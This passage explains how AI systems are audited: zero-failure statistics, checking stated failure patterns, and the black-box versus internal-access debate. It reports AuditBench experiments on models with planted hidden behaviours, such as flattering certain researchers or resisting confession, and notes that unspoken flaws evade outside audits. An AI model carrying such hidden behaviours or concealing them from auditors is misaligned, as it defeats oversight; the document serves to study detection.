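The conclusion to draw from a sample with no failures also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare its starting assumption to a legal presumption. Suppose a rule requires a failure rate below 1%, and 100 random tests all pass. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass all 100 tests with a probability of 37%, so the sample cannot show either that the system meets the rule or that it breaks it. The system therefore passes the audit if the law presumes compliance, but if the developer has to prove compliance, about 200 more tests without a failure would be necessary.

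### Checking a stated pattern on fresh tests

A search often ends with a description of a failure, such as "misses aircraft over mountains in low light". The language model wrote this description to fit results it had already seen, so those results can't confirm it. Some patterns will fit by chance. If each of the 191 keyword pairs in the aircraft audit appeared in three tests, and a fifth of all tests failed for unrelated reasons, then on average one or two pairs (191 × 0.2³ ≈ 1.5) would fail all three tests.

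Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, measured how well language models infer rules from a black box's behaviour. GPT-4o saw examples of inputs and outputs and had to state the hidden rule. The black boxes were short programs that process lists of numbers, rules for generating strings of letters, and equations for how much a buyer values different goods. GPT-4o's scores peaked at about ten examples, while Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each candidate rule after every example, continued to improve up to 100.

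Human experts examined 20 of the model's failures for each kind of black box and found two main errors. In overcomplicating, the model states a rule with more conditions than the evidence supports. In overlooking, it ignores some of the examples or gives a rule that is too general. Overcomplicating accounted for 17 of the 20 failures on programs, and overlooking for 16 of the 20 on equations. On letter strings, eight failures were overcomplicating, 11 were overlooking, and one was neither.

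To detect both errors in the aircraft example, the tester can run fresh tests inside the stated pattern and just outside it. A program should draw the remaining categories at random, so that the agent can't select scenes that suit its explanation. Suppose 20 new scenes of each type give these results:

| | Low light | Daylight |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 16 failures | 15 failures |
| Open fields | 1 failure | 2 failures |

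The detector fails over mountains at any time of day. The model added low light as an unnecessary condition, perhaps because most of its mountain scenes happened to be at twilight. A repair team relying on this description would have collected twilight pictures and left most of the weakness unfixed.

If only six of the 20 scenes with mountains and low light had failed, and no scenes outside that group, the pattern would have been too general. The model would have failed to account for the 14 scenes that passed, or for similar scenes in the earlier history. The tester could compare the six failures with the 14 passes to look for a condition missing from the pattern, such as snow, and then test the revised pattern on another fresh set.

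Geng and colleagues also found that GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries, though it still fell short of Bayesian inference. It did worse when it was given the same queries and answers as a finished record, without the analysis it had written along the way. A language model that only reads the log of a search may therefore write a poorer summary than the model that ran it. Pausing to analyse the results every five queries raised the score on programs from 43 to 51 out of 100. These models are old, so a current model might do better on the same tasks. The black boxes always gave the same answer to the same query, and a noisy detector would be harder to explain.

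### The case against black-box audits

Some limits remain however carefully the tester works. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries can show that failures exist but can't rule them out. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they will miss a fault that appears only in response to an unusual trigger. An outsider also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match its reasoning.

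An auditor with access to a model's weights can use stronger methods, such as calculating which small change to an input would bring the model closer to failing, or briefly retraining the model to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery, while an auditor with internal access could check whether the model's internal state contains any information about the user's political views. If it doesn't, the model can't be adapting its answers to them. The researchers also want auditors to see training data and internal test results, which can show where to look for failures.

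Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, but reply that it should be the minimum for any audit. They point out that a failure in response to a query is definitely the system's own behaviour, whereas evidence from code or training data is less conclusive. The same black-box test also works on different systems and keeps working after a developer changes how a system is built. But black-box testing can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

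In experiments on AuditBench, the set of models with planted behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditing agent five tools that use a model's internals. On the models that were easiest to audit, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40% to 47%, but the agent reached 87% with the best black-box tool. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No internal tool helped the agent find it, while a black-box tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed it in 29 of 32 runs. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse on average with the internal tools than with ordinary chat.

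This evidence is weaker than it looks. The best black-box tools depend on options that many public chatbots don't offer, such as writing the beginning of the model's reply. Their advantage largely disappeared on the hardest models. The agent also often failed to use good evidence from the internal tools, which a skilled person might have used better. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find by asking. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that readily put their planted bias into words (correlation 0.79). A real flaw that the model never mentions could be much harder to detect from outside.

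Casper and colleagues are right to doubt claims that a model is free of a fault, because no steered black-box search can show this for a general-purpose model. Random sampling can put an upper bound on how often failures occur in ordinary use, but the bound holds only while use stays the same, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who picks the inputs. Internal access doesn't yet solve this problem either, since Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thoroughly analysing a large model's workings is still an open problem. Their argument is much weaker against reports of failures that a search did find, because a failure that a person has confirmed and can reproduce is evidence of a fault whatever access the auditor had.

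### A checklist for a reported search

Confirmed failures are therefore still worth fixing even if the report of the search fails every check below. The checks apply to the broader claims that usually accompany such failures.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the methods have the same tests, failure check, starting results, number of attempts and budget? | Reject the claim that one controller is better. |
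| Did random sampling without repeats and a classical optimiser also run? | The tests may simply be easy to fail. |
| Is the difference large compared with the variation between runs? | Treat the methods as tied. |
| Do the costs include the controller's tokens and the time people spent checking? | Reject claims about efficiency. |
| Did a person check a random sample of each method's reported failures, including late ones? | Treat the total as a count of the judge's verdicts. |
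| Did someone group the failures by how they happened and check the groups? | Reject claims about breadth. |
| Does any failure rate come from random draws from real use, or from tests with known selection probabilities? | Reject the rate and keep the examples. |
| If the search found nothing, were its tests independent random draws? | Don't use the 3/n rule. Ask whether the controller could find planted faults. |
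| Did fresh tests inside and just outside the stated pattern confirm it? | Treat the pattern as a guess. |
| Does the report state what access, tools and instructions the controller had? | Nobody can repeat the search or judge what it could have missed. |
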